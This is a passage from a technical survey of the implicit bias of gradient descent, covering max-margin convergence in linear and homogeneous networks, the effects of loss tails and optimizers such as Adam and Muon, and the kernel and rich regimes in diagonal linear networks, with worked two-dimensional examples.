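However, the theorem covers δ only down to a threshold. If the inputs are scaled to length at most 1 and γ is the largest margin that any unit vector achieves, this threshold is at most 1 − γ, so in general the theorem guarantees a cosine of about γ. The guarantee rises to √γ at best, when the average signed point lies almost along the max-margin direction. For γ = 0.1, these cosines correspond to angles of 84° and 72°, which are not much better than a right angle.

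The constants are also enormous. Before Bao absorbs them into the O-notation, the bound reads, up to a further small term that helps,

V(t) ≤ V(0) − (κγ²/2) ln(1 + ln(L(0)γ²t)/(ργ² + ln 2)),

where L(0) is the initial loss, ρ is the initial norm of the weights and κ depends on the geometry of the data. Take γ = 0.5 and suppose that the average signed point has a margin of 0.9. Then κ is about 0.086, and the guaranteed time for going from a right angle to 60° is at least of the order of e to the power 10²⁰. So the theorem establishes the shape of the early curve, but it can't explain why real runs align quickly.

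Bao's simulation is the evidence that they do. It ran gradient descent with the exponential loss on two datasets, one with a larger margin than the other. In both, the direction covered most of its path in the early iterations, and the cosine levelled off while the norm was still growing slowly. The cosine reached in this short time was also higher than the guaranteed γ, and Bao lists the gap as an open problem. The two-point example has the same gap. After scaling, Bao's threshold corresponds to a cosine of 0.34, but the run from zero has a cosine of 0.97 from the start.

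Much stronger finite-time results are available if the aim is a good margin on most examples rather than closeness to ŵ. Shamir (2021), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, notes that the 1/ln t bound alone guarantees a positive margin on every example only after a time of order e^(1/γ) or more, which is about 10⁴³ for γ = 0.01. Shamir then proves that gradient flow from zero on the average exponential loss has, at time T, a normalised margin above (1 − α)γ/2 on all but a fraction (γ²T)^(−α) of the examples, for any α between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.01, T = 10⁸ and α = ½, the margin is above γ/4 on at least 99% of the examples. Shamir's bound on the test error therefore levels off with longer training instead of rising.

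The key step in Shamir's proof is itself a statement about norms. Let w* be any weight vector whose loss is no higher than the loss at time T. Since the loss is convex, gradient flow never moves away from w* before T, so ‖w(T) − w*‖ ≤ ‖w*‖ for a run from zero, and hence

‖w(T)‖ ≤ 2‖w*‖.

The norm is therefore at most twice the smallest norm that achieves an equally low loss. This version of the minimum-norm claim is looser by a factor of 2, but it holds at every moment, not only in the limit.

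### Why the tail of the loss matters

The proof sketch relied on support vectors contributing exponentially more to the gradient than other examples as the weights grow. This doesn't happen when the loss decays like a power of the margin. For ℓ(z) = 1/z, the gradient from an example with margin z has a coefficient of size 1/z², so if one margin is twice another, the ratio of their coefficients is 4 however large the weights become. Every example then influences the final direction.

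The choice of loss can determine whether gradient flow converges to the max-margin direction. Suppose the data are one signed point at (1, 0) and a thousand copies of (0, 1). The max-margin direction is (1, 1)/√2, with margin 0.71, because duplicating a point doesn't change the margin. With the exponential loss, gradient flow from zero gives w = (ln(1 + t), ln(1 + 1000t)). The two weights never differ by more than ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, so their ratio tends to 1, but it only falls to 1.1 at t ≈ 10³⁰. With the loss 1/z, gradient flow from (1, 1) gives w₁³ = 1 + 3t and w₂³ = 1 + 3000t, so the ratio w₂/w₁ tends to 10 and the margin tends to 0.10.

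*Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (Ji, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) compares gradient descent with the regularisation path for convex losses that decrease strictly to zero. The regularisation path is the curve traced by the lowest-loss weights of norm at most B as B increases. If either one converges to a direction, the other converges to the same direction. For exponential tails this is always the max-margin direction. For a loss with the tail z^(−b) a limit direction also exists, but its margin can be much smaller than the best possible. On some datasets of n examples it is of order n^(−1/(b+1)), while the best margin stays constant as n grows. With b = 1 and a million examples, that is a factor of about a thousand. The paper also constructs a loss that alternates between e^(−z) and 1/z, for which the direction oscillates forever.

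So in all these cases where a limit exists, gradient descent converges to the same direction as the ℓ2-constrained solution. With polynomial tails, though, the constrained solution need not point toward the shortest separating vector.

### Other algorithms, other margins

The ℓ2 norm comes from the algorithm. Steepest descent in a norm ‖·‖ chooses the step v that minimises ∇L·v + ½‖v‖². For the ℓ2 norm, this is the ordinary gradient step. For the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute entry), *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) gives the solution, in which every weight moves by the same amount, against the sign of its gradient entry. For the ℓ1 norm, only the weight with the largest absolute gradient entry moves, which is coordinate descent.

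Gunasekar and colleagues found no such norm for the end point of steepest descent with the squared loss. With the exponential loss, they proved that the normalised margin converges to the largest margin possible in the chosen norm, for every separable dataset, every starting point and suitably small steps.

For infinitely small steps the proof is short. Let v be the speed of the weights, measured in the chosen norm. Steepest descent lowers the loss at the rate v². If a vector of norm 1 has margin γ on every example, then the gradient component along it is at least γL in size, which forces v ≥ γL. So −ln L increases at the rate v²/L, which is at least γv, and after integration

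−ln L(t) ≥ γ‖w(t)‖ − C

for some constant C. The smallest margin is at least −ln L, because its own exponential is one of the terms of L. Dividing by the norm, the normalised margin is at least γ − C/‖w(t)‖, and the last term vanishes as the weights diverge.

The choice of norm can change predictions. On the single signed point (1, 2), gradient descent converges in direction to (1, 2), sign-based descent to (1, 1) and coordinate descent to (0, 1). These directions give the new input (3, −2) scores of −1, 1 and −2, so sign-based descent predicts a different class from the other two. Coordinate descent is the oldest example of implicit bias in classification. AdaBoost, a method from the 1990s that combines many weak classifiers, is coordinate descent on the exponential loss, and with small enough steps it finds the classifier with the largest ℓ1 margin. Gunasekar and colleagues note that it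 can converge to a different direction if each step size is chosen to lower the loss as much as possible.

Adaptive methods may not converge to the ℓ2 max-margin direction. AdaGrad divides each gradient entry by the square root of the sum of its past squares. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that these sums stay finite on separable data, so the starting point and step size can affect the classifier's direction even in the limit. Adam uses a running average instead of a sum and adds a small constant ε to the divisor (10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch). Soudry and colleagues ran Adam for two million epochs on a small dataset, and it had not converged to the ℓ2 max-margin direction.

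Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, reconcile this with an earlier proof that Adam with ε > 0 eventually reaches that direction. While the gradients are much larger than ε, Adam's steps depend mostly on their signs, and the classifier nearly maximises the ℓ∞ margin. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the steps become proportional to the gradient. By then the norm of the weights is of order ln(1/ε), so turning them means moving them a comparable distance in steps that keep shrinking.

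With step sizes that shrink like 1/√t, Adam's steps start to behave differently after on the order of ln²(1/ε) iterations, or about 340 for the default ε. Reaching a fixed ℓ2 margin that no ℓ∞-optimal classifier attains takes on the order of ε^(−2c) iterations, where c is a positive constant that Fan and Szepesvári do not determine. If c were ½, that would be 10⁸ iterations at the default ε. The analysis covers full-batch Adam with small ε on linear models. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) studies steepest descent in homogeneous networks.

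## Logistic loss on deep networks: a first-order condition, not a minimum

For a linear classifier, the max-margin problem has only one KKT point, so a limiting direction that satisfies the KKT conditions must be the max-margin direction. A network with more than one layer can have several KKT points with different norms. The main theorem about such networks shows that gradient flow converges in direction to one of them, which need not be the one with the smallest norm.

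### The theorem

Let qᵢ(θ) be the margin of example i, and let the loss be L(θ) = e^(−q₁) + … + e^(−qₙ). Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, assume that

- the output is homogeneous of some degree D, as it is for a ReLU network with D layers and no bias terms;
- the output is regular enough for the chain rule to hold along the path of training, which allows for the kink in the ReLU;
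- at some time the loss falls below 1.

A total loss below 1 means that every term e^(−qᵢ) is below 1, so every margin is positive and the network classifies all its training data correctly. The theorem applies from that point in training onward and doesn't show that training reaches it. It extends to the logistic loss, with a threshold of ln 2, and to the cross-entropy loss.

Under these assumptions, gradient flow drives the loss to zero and the norm to infinity. Every limit point of the direction θ/‖θ‖ is the direction of a KKT point of the max-margin problem of minimising ½‖θ‖² subject to every margin being at least 1.

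Lyu and Li prove the same for gradient descent with small steps, but only if the output is twice continuously differentiable away from the origin. This condition excludes ReLU networks but allows, for example, networks that square their activations.

The loss falls like 1/(t (ln t)^(2−2/D)) and the norm grows like (ln t)^(1/D). With D = 1, these are the rates for linear classifiers. With five layers (D = 5), going from t = 10³ to t = 10⁶ doubles ln t but increases the norm by only about 15%.

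### Why the margin rises

Multiplying θ by c multiplies every margin by c^D, so the natural normalised margin is the smallest margin, q_min, divided by ‖θ‖^D. This quantity can fall for short periods, so Lyu and Li track a smoothed version,

γ̃ = ln(1/L) / ‖θ‖^D.

The loss lies between e^(−q_min) and n·e^(−q_min), so ln(1/L) lies between q_min − ln n and q_min. The two versions of the margin therefore get closer as the norm grows.

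To see that γ̃ never falls, write ρ for ‖θ‖. Differentiating qᵢ(cθ) = c^D qᵢ(θ) with respect to c at c = 1 gives ∇qᵢ·θ = D qᵢ. Since dθ/dt is the sum of the vectors e^(−qᵢ)∇qᵢ, the norm grows according to

ρ dρ/dt = θ·dθ/dt = D Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ)qᵢ ≥ D L ln(1/L).

The inequality holds because every margin is at least ln(1/L). The loss meanwhile falls at the rate ‖dθ/dt‖², which has a part that lengthens θ and a part that turns it:

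‖dθ/dt‖² = (dρ/dt)² + ρ²‖d(θ/ρ)/dt‖².

Combining these facts,

d/dt ln ln(1/L) = ‖dθ/dt‖² / (L ln(1/L)) ≥ D‖dθ/dt‖² / (ρ dρ/dt) ≥ D d/dt ln ρ.

The left side minus the right side is the growth rate of ln γ̃, so γ̃ never decreases. The last step drops the component of the velocity that changes the direction of θ, so γ̃ strictly increases whenever that direction changes.

The KKT conditions follow from this. No θ of norm 1 has a margin above some fixed maximum, so γ̃ is bounded, which limits how much the direction can turn while ln ρ goes to infinity. There are therefore arbitrarily late times when the direction hardly changes as the norm grows, and the velocity points almost along θ. The velocity is a sum of margin gradients with positive weights e^(−qᵢ), and when the norm is large, almost all of the weight is on the examples with the smallest margins. So at these times θ is nearly a nonnegative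 combination of those examples' margin gradients, which is the KKT condition up to scale.

The theorem does not establish whether the direction of θ converges. Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function, based on one shaped like a Mexican hat, for which the direction circles forever. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) rules this out for networks made of linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. The proof requires the network's output to be definable in an o-minimal structure, a condition that excludes endless oscillation. For such networks the curve traced by θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, so the direction converges, as does the normalised margin of every training example.

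Ji and Telgarsky trained a homogeneous version of the image classifier AlexNet on CIFAR-10 to a loss of about 10⁻⁸. Its normalised margins settled, as did those of a standard DenseNet, which their theorem doesn't cover because of its skip connections and biases.

With ordinary step sizes, the margin grows slowly. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a step size of 0.01, and after 10,000 epochs its normalised margin was about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the normalised margin reached about 0.0012, at a loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. The network trained with increasing step sizes was also more robust to small changes in its inputs.

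### Two KKT points by hand

The model u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂ with the single example (1, 2) has exactly two KKT points, up to signs. One is (1, 0), which a run reaches if u₂ starts at exactly zero. The other is the minimum, (0, 1/√2), which has half the squared norm.

Gradient flow follows

du₁/dt = 2u₁e^(−q) and du₂/dt = 4u₂e^(−q),

where q is the margin, so whenever u₁ grows by a factor c, u₂ grows by c². Unless u₂ starts at zero, it therefore eventually dominates and the run finds the minimum, although from (1, 0.1) it doesn't even catch up with u₁ until the loss is e^(−300).

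Another result of Lyu and Li helps to explain why (1, 0) satisfies the first-order condition. For smooth models, the limiting direction is always the exact max-margin solution of a linear model whose features are the network's gradients at the limiting parameters. At (1, 0) the gradient of the margin is (2, 0). Its second component is zero because a small u₂ has only a second-order effect on the margin, so u₂ can't increase the linear model's margin.

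In this example only an exact zero leads to the worse point, and random initialisation practically never produces one. With a third layer the worse point becomes much easier to reach. If the score on the same example is u₁³x₁ + u₂³x₂, then under gradient flow 1/u₁ falls at the rate 3e^(−q) and 1/u₂ at the rate 6e^(−q). Starting from (3, 1), 1/u₁ falls from 1/3 to 0 while 1/u₂ falls from 1 to 1/3. The first weight therefore goes to infinity, the second never exceeds 3, and the direction tends to (1, 0). The KKT point in that direction has squared norm 1, but the minimum is (0, 0.79), with squared norm 0.63.

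Every start with u₁ > 2u₂ > 0, about 30% of all directions with two positive weights, ends the same way. The point (1, 0) is now a local minimum, since a small u₂ adds u₂² to the squared norm and reduces the rest of it by only an amount of order u₂³. So the theorem holds for any start that fits the data, but the starting point can determine which KKT point the run reaches, even after infinite training.

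### Which architectures reach a minimum

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) determines which architectures guarantee that the limit is a global minimum, which guarantee only a local minimum, and which guarantee neither.

The clearest positive result is for fully connected linear networks, whose layers multiply by weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. At any depth, gradient flow that reaches a loss below 1 converges in direction to a global minimum of the minimum-norm problem. In the limit, all the weight matrices have rank one and equal norms, and each is aligned with the next, which gives the smallest parameter norm for a given linear function. Ji and Telgarsky had already shown that this function is the ℓ2 max-margin classifier, so depth doesn't change the predictions.

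For ReLU networks, two hidden neurons and two examples are enough for a counterexample. The inputs are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1, and the network computes v₁·max(0, w₁·x) + v₂·max(0, w₂·x). Suppose that initially the first neuron is active (has a positive input) on both examples, the second is active on neither, and v₁ is positive. The second neuron then receives no gradient and never changes, while the first grows without bound. Rescaled so that both margins are 1, the limiting network consists of the first neuron alone, with w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2 and a squared norm of 8.

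Using one neuron per example gives a much smaller squared norm. A neuron that points along its own input produces an output of 1 there with a squared norm of 1.94 and is inactive on the other input, so the total is 3.88. The limit isn't a local minimum either. If w₁ tilts slightly toward the first input and the second neuron makes up the small drop in output on the second input, the squared norm falls.

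The conditions on the initial weights hold with positive probability under standard random initialisation. For two weight vectors in uniformly random directions, they hold in about 0.6% of runs, counting both orders of the neurons. Vardi and colleagues also show that the limit can be worse than the minimum by any factor if the two inputs are closer to opposite directions. With inputs (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the squared norm of the limit is 200, while the minimum is 4. But the initial weights are then less likely to meet the conditions, and the share of runs that do falls to about 1 in 100,000. A network with hundreds of neurons would almost always start with some that are active on exactly one of the two inputs, so this counterexample gives little information about wide networks.

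The table lists the guarantees for the KKT point that gradient flow reaches. "None" means that for some dataset and some initialization, the point is not even a local minimum.

| Network and condition | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | Global minimum | None |
| Depth 2, some weights missing, none shared | None | None |
| The same, and no hidden neuron has zero weights in the limit | Global minimum | None |
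| The same, and every example gives every hidden neuron a nonzero input | Global minimum | Local minimum |
| Depth 2 with shared weights, and nonzero inputs to all hidden neurons | None | None |
| Depth 3 or more, some weights missing, and nonzero inputs to all hidden neurons | None | None |
| Any depth, each layer judged separately | Global minimum | None |
| Any depth, each layer judged separately, and nonzero inputs to all neurons | Global minimum | Local minimum |

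The second row includes diagonal networks, in which each hidden neuron sees one input coordinate. Its counterexample is essentially the u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂ model with u₂ starting at zero. The third row excludes such dead neurons, which restores the global minimum for linear networks. Vardi and colleagues argue that gradient descent in practice often ends without dead neurons, which would make the third row more relevant.

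At depth 3, Vardi and colleagues' counterexample is a diagonal network that starts with all weights equal to 1 and trains on the single input (1, 1). By symmetry both coordinates grow equally, and the limit has squared norm 3.78, while a network that uses only one coordinate reaches the same margin with squared norm 3. But if one coordinate starts slightly larger in every layer, the limit uses only that coordinate. Most of the "None" entries rest on special starts like this one. The fully connected ReLU network of depth 2 is the only case where they show that a random start can fail.

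In linear networks, even with shared weights, each layer always has the smallest possible norm given the other layers, because fixing those layers leaves a linear max-margin problem. Lowering the norm therefore requires changing at least two layers at once. In ReLU networks, a layer's norm may not be the smallest possible given the other layers, as a counterexample with four hidden neurons shows.

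### Linear convolutional networks

For linear networks with shared weights, the limiting function is known even though the parameters may not reach a minimum. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies networks whose hidden layers are circular convolutions. Each of these layers slides one filter, as long as the input, along the input and wraps around at the end. Such a network can compute any linear function, as a fully connected linear network can.

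The discrete Fourier transform writes a vector as a sum of waves. For a vector (a, b), the coefficients are (a + b)/√2 for the constant part and (a − b)/√2 for the alternating part. A convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients one by one, so the network is diagonal in these coordinates. The same calculation as for w = u^D − v^D gives an induced complexity of D times the sum of |β̂ₖ|^(2/D), where β̂ₖ are the Fourier coefficients of the linear function β.

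At depth 2, gradient descent on the exponential loss converges in direction to the classifier whose Fourier coefficients have the smallest ℓ1 norm among those with margins of at least 1. For depth D > 2, Gunasekar and colleagues prove only that the limit is a stationary point of the corresponding nonconvex problem, which has the exponent 2/D in place of 1. In both cases they assume that the loss goes to zero and that the parameters and gradients converge in direction. Their results hold for almost all datasets and starting points.

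On the single example (1, 2), changing only the architecture changes the direction to which gradient descent converges. The Fourier coefficients of (1, 2) are 3/√2 and −1/√2, so the β with margin 1 whose Fourier coefficients have the smallest ℓ1 norm uses only the constant component, which gives β = (1/3, 1/3). A depth-2 convolutional network therefore converges to the direction (1, 1). A fully connected linear network converges to (1, 2), and a depth-2 diagonal network converges to (0, 1) for all but exceptional initialisations. These are the same three directions that sign-based descent, gradient descent and coordinate descent, respectively, produced in the linear classifier.

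Practical convolutional networks use filters much shorter than the input, and Gunasekar and colleagues leave the induced complexity of those open.

### Very wide networks with two layers

With enough neurons, a two-layer network can escape the bad KKT points. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) let the number of neurons go to infinity and describe the network by the distribution of its neurons' weights. The output is an average of terms φ(wⱼ, x), each homogeneous of degree 2 in wⱼ, the weights of neuron j.

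They prove that if the neurons initially cover every direction, gradient flow converges to a function with the largest margin among all functions whose variation norm is at most 1. The variation norm of f is the smallest average of ‖wⱼ‖² among all networks that compute f, which is the induced complexity R(f) with an average in place of the sum. So for these networks, the minimum-norm claim is true as a statement about functions, and the minimum is global.

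The u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂ example shows roughly why. Each neuron grows at a relative rate that depends on its direction. If some direction offered a better margin than the ones in use, the neurons pointing there would grow faster and eventually dominate, just as u₂ overtakes u₁ unless u₂ starts at exactly zero. When neurons initially cover every direction, some already point in any such better direction. Chizat and Bach note that if all the neurons start identical, they stay identical, and the limit is typically not the best one.

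The theorem assumes that the distribution of directions converges, which Chizat and Bach leave as an open question. It also requires φ to be differentiable, which allows the squared ReLU but not the ReLU. For the ReLU, they have only a partial result, under an assumption they call arguably too strong. The theorem gives no bound on the number of neurons or the training time needed.

Ji and Telgarsky give a version for finitely many squared-ReLU neurons. The limiting margin is within 4ε of the global maximum if, at some time, the neurons' directions come within ε of every possible direction and are already within ε of their limits. The number of neurons needed to cover all directions this finely grows exponentially with the input dimension.

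Chizat and Bach's experiments suggest that networks with far fewer neurons than the theorem assumes still behave as it predicts. They trained ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on data whose class depended on only two of the input coordinates. Training both layers gave a lower test error than training only the output layer, which leads to the max-margin classifier for a fixed kernel. Their bound on the test error is consistent with this result. For the variation norm, the exponent in the bound depends on the number of relevant dimensions rather than the total number.

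### Adam and Muon

With Adam or Muon, the norm in the KKT problem isn't the ℓ2 norm. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that the limiting direction is a KKT point of the same max-margin problem, with ‖θ‖ measured in a norm that depends on the optimiser:

- For gradient descent with momentum it is the ℓ2 norm.
- For Adam it is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute value of any parameter.
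- For Muon it is the largest singular value found in any of the weight matrices.
- For the common combination of Muon on the weight matrices and Adam on the remaining parameters, it is the larger of the last two norms, with a weight that depends on the ratio of their learning rates.

The difference can change what a network learns. In the u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂ example with both weights initially positive, gradient flow ends at a function proportional to x₂, the sparse solution that the ℓ2 norm favours in this architecture. Sign-based descent, which Adam approximates, raises both weights equally fast, so their direction tends to (1, 1) and the function to a multiple of x₁ + x₂. This matches the solution of the ℓ∞ problem, u₁ = u₂ = 0.58, up to scale.

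Gronich and Vardi analyse continuous-time versions of the optimisers on smooth homogeneous models. They assume that the parameters' direction converges with a positive margin, and that the learning rate shrinks faster than t^(1/D−1) but slowly enough for its integral to diverge, which rules out a constant learning rate. They also remove the small constant ε from Adam's divisor. An earlier analysis of a simplified Adam on homogeneous networks kept ε and found a bias toward the ℓ2 margin, which matches the late phase that Fan and Szepesvári describe for linear models.

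For ReLU networks the theorem needs an extra condition, which holds if each neuron's pattern of active and inactive examples eventually stops changing. In Gronich and Vardi's experiments on ReLU networks, the patterns didn't appear to stop changing, but the margins still behaved as predicted. They trained two-layer networks to classify 2,048 MNIST digits as even or odd, down to a loss of 10⁻⁸. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest ℓ2 margin, and Muon reached the largest margin in its own norm. Signum, a sign-based method with momentum, reached the largest ℓ∞ margin, followed by Adam.

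### Networks that are not homogeneous

Skip connections, most bias terms and many activation functions break homogeneity. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to nearly homogeneous networks, where the error in the identity ∇f·θ = D f grows more slowly than ‖θ‖^D. This covers many networks with skip connections.

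The model f = x + ux is nearly homogeneous of degree 1, because ∇f·u = ux differs from f by x however large u becomes. For the single example x = 1 with label +1, the normalised margin is (1 + u)/u. It falls toward 1 as u grows, so it can shrink throughout training. Cai and colleagues therefore subtract a correction for the departure from exact homogeneity before dividing by the norm. In this example the correction is 2, and the corrected margin (u − 1)/u rises as u grows.

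The correction makes the starting condition stricter. A homogeneous network needs only a loss small enough to guarantee correct classification. A nearly homogeneous network needs a loss small enough to outweigh the error term, and for degrees above 1 this threshold can become stricter as the norm grows. In the example, the margin must exceed 2, whereas a homogeneous model would need only a positive margin. Cai and colleagues prove that gradient flow from zero meets the condition for a two-layer network with skip connections. For other networks, they show that parameters meeting it exist if the network can separate the data, which doesn't imply that training finds them.

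After that point, as before, the norm diverges, the direction converges, and the limit is a KKT point of a max-margin problem. But the problem involves a simplified network, the limit of f(rθ; x)/r^D as r goes to infinity, which keeps only the highest-degree terms. For x + ux this is ux, so the skip connection doesn't affect the limiting direction. Cai and colleagues prove these results for the exponential loss and, under further technical conditions, extend them to gradient descent with any step size.

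## Squared loss on diagonal linear networks: the initialisation decides the norm

Under squared loss, training ends at finite parameters, so the effect of the initialisation never becomes negligible, whereas it does for a linear classifier trained forever. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar et al., 2020) derives exactly how the initialisation affects the end point for the model w = u² − v². This model is equivalent to a two-layer diagonal linear network. If the two weights attached to a hidden unit start with equal magnitude, their magnitudes stay equal, so one number can represent both.

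If every entry of u and v starts at the same value α > 0, the weights w start at zero for every α, so α changes neither the initial predictions nor the set of functions the model can represent.

### Solving the flow

Take the loss ½‖Xw − y‖² and let r = Xw − y be the errors. Under gradient flow,

duᵢ/dt = −2(Xᵀr)ᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2(Xᵀr)ᵢvᵢ,

so uᵢ and vᵢ grow or shrink exponentially at opposite rates, and their product stays at α². Let ν be −4 times the integral of r over time, with one entry per example. At the end of the run,

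wᵢ = α²(e^((Xᵀν)ᵢ) − e^(−(Xᵀν)ᵢ)) = 2α² sinh((Xᵀν)ᵢ).

Inverting this gives arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²) = (Xᵀν)ᵢ. The left side is the i-th entry of the gradient of

Q(w) = α² Σᵢ q(wᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

So at the end point the gradient of Q is a weighted sum of the training inputs, which is the KKT condition for minimising Q subject to Xw = y. Since Q is strictly convex, only one fit satisfies this condition. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that if the run reaches zero loss, it ends at the fit with the smallest Q. Gradient flow on u and v is mirror descent on w with Q as the potential.

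For small z, q(z) is about z²/4. When α is large, Q is therefore close to Σ wᵢ²/(4α²), and minimising it gives the fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm of w. For large |z|, q(z) is about |z|(ln|z| − 1), so when α is small,

Q(w) ≈ ln(1/α²) ‖w‖₁ + Σᵢ |wᵢ|(ln|wᵢ| − 1).

The first term dominates as α goes to 0, and the end point tends to the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. But the term's coefficient grows only logarithmically in 1/α, and is just 9.2 at α = 0.01.

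### The data point (1, 2) again

For the input (1, 2) with target 5, ν must satisfy 2α²(sinh ν + 2 sinh 2ν) = 5. The table gives the solutions and the squared norm of all four parameters at the end of the run.

| Starting value α | End point (w₁, w₂) | Squared parameter norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 400 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 5.06 |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.42) | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) | 2.51 |
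| limit α → 0 | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 |

The smallest squared parameter norm that fits the data is 2.5, which gradient descent attains only in the limit α → 0. With α = 10, it reaches the same w as plain linear regression started from zero, but its parameters have 160 times the minimum squared norm. A run started at exactly α = 0 doesn't reach the limit, because all gradients are zero there and the parameters never move.

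A small start gives a sparse fit because the parameters grow at different rates. While the prediction is still near zero, u₂ grows like e^(20t) and u₁ like e^(10t). By the time u₂ has grown by a factor of 1/α, u₁ has grown by only 1/√α, so w₁ ≈ u₁² is still of order α.

### How small the start has to be

The first weight vanishes quickly as α shrinks in this example because the first input is only half as large as the second. In general, for a single example with two positive inputs x₁ < x₂, w₁ shrinks like α to the power 2(1 − x₁/x₂). For the input (1.8, 2), the power is 0.2, so getting w₁ down to 0.01 requires α ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹², compared with 0.006 for the input (1, 2).

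Woodworth and colleagues prove that, for any dataset, the solution's ℓ1 norm is within a factor 1 + ε of the smallest possible if α is exponentially small in 1/ε. For the ℓ2 norm, an α that grows like 1/√ε is enough. These conditions are sufficient but can be far from necessary. For the input (1, 2) and ε = 0.1, the ℓ1 bound requires α ≤ 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, but any α up to 0.35 is enough. But they also show that an α of the form d^(−c/ε), for d weights and some constant c, is necessary for Q to approximate the ℓ1 norm to within ε on all weight vectors at once.

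Whether the ℓ1 end is better depends on the true weights. The fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm recovers every true weight vector with at most s nonzero entries exactly when, for every nonzero vector z orthogonal to all inputs, any s entries of z have a smaller sum of absolute values than the rest (Chou, Maly and Rauhut, 2026, *Compressive Sensing*). For the single input (1, 2), these z are the multiples of (2, −1), whose second entry is smaller in absolute value than the first. Training from a tiny initialisation therefore recovers true weights of (0, 2.5) but not (5, 0).

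If the inputs are Gaussian and only k of the d true weights are nonzero, the smallest-ℓ1 fit needs on the order of k log d examples to predict well, while the smallest-ℓ2 fit needs on the order of d. In simulations, Woodworth and colleagues found that the test error fell as α decreased. With barely enough examples, α had to be extremely small for good predictions, but with slightly more, a much larger α sufficed. They also note that training takes longer to move away from zero when α is small.

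### Kernel and rich regimes

The two ends of this range have names that apply to any model. Near its starting parameters θ₀, a model f is approximately linear in its parameters:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Training is in the kernel, or lazy, regime if the linear approximation of the model around θ₀ stays accurate for the whole run. The model then behaves like a linear regression whose inputs are the gradients ∇f(θ₀), and training finds the fit that changes the parameters least. Training is in the rich regime if the parameters move far enough to change the gradients.

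In the diagonal network, the gradient at the start is (2αx, −2αx). Each half is a multiple of the input, so the kernel regime gives the w with the smallest ℓ2 norm. On the input (1, 2), no parameter changes by more than 0.5% during training with α = 10, but u₂ grows by a factor of 15.6 with α = 0.1.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a simple criterion for squared loss. Training is lazy if

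κ = (initial error) × (size of the second derivative of f) / (size of the gradient of f)²

is much smaller than 1. On the input (1, 2), the initial error is 5, the second derivative has size 4 and the squared gradient has size 40α², so κ = 1/(2α²). That is 0.005 for α = 10, 0.5 for α = 1 and 50 for α = 0.1.

Their main theorem concerns a model that outputs zero at initialisation and whose output they multiply by a factor. For a homogeneous model, enlarging the initial parameters has the same effect. If the loss is strongly convex, as squared loss is, and the model's gradients at the training examples are linearly independent at initialisation, the predictions of the model and its linear approximation differ by at most an amount inversely proportional to the factor, however long training lasts. For other smooth losses the bound covers only a fixed length of time, and with the exponential loss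 the same diagonal network eventually leaves the kernel regime.

Increasing the width can have the same effect as a large initialisation. Suppose each input has k hidden units, so that wᵢ is a sum of k products whose factors all start as independent normal numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Woodworth and colleagues prove that for very large k, if the initial w goes to zero, the end point minimises Q with α² = kσ²/2. With 20,000 units per input and σ = 0.01, this gives α = 1, although the initial weights wᵢ are typically only about 0.014 in size. So a run can be well on the way to the kernel regime even if its initial predictions are tiny.

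Real networks seem to do worse in the kernel regime. Woodworth and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST with the cross-entropy loss, scaling a standard initialisation by different factors. Every network classified all the training images correctly. The test error was about 1.4% for factors up to 2 and about 2.4% for factors of 50 or more, close to the 2.7% they got by training the output layer alone. In all their network experiments, the standard initialisation was small enough for good test error but close to the kernel regime. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for image classification lose accuracy when training becomes lazy, and they doubt that lazy training explains the success of deep networks.

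### The smallest Q is not the nearest fit

A natural guess is that gradient flow ends at the fit closest to its start, as in linear regression, with distance measured between parameter vectors. Woodworth and colleagues tested this guess by comparing Q with

R_α(w) = the smallest ‖θ − θ₀‖² among all θ = (u, v) that compute w.

Minimising either R_α or Q gives the smallest ℓ1 norm as α goes to 0 and the smallest ℓ2 norm as α grows. Between these limits, neither function is a rescaling of the other, since R_α comes from the root of a polynomial and Q contains an arcsinh.

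On a single example, one can write out both end points. The nearest fit has uᵢ = α/(1 − λxᵢ) and vᵢ = α/(1 + λxᵢ) for some number λ, whereas gradient flow gives uᵢ = αe^(νxᵢ/2) and vᵢ = αe^(−νxᵢ/2). For the input (1, 2):

| Starting value α | Nearest fit | Gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 1 | (0.82, 2.09) | (0.92, 2.04) |
| 0.1 | (0.03, 2.48) | (0.155, 2.42) |

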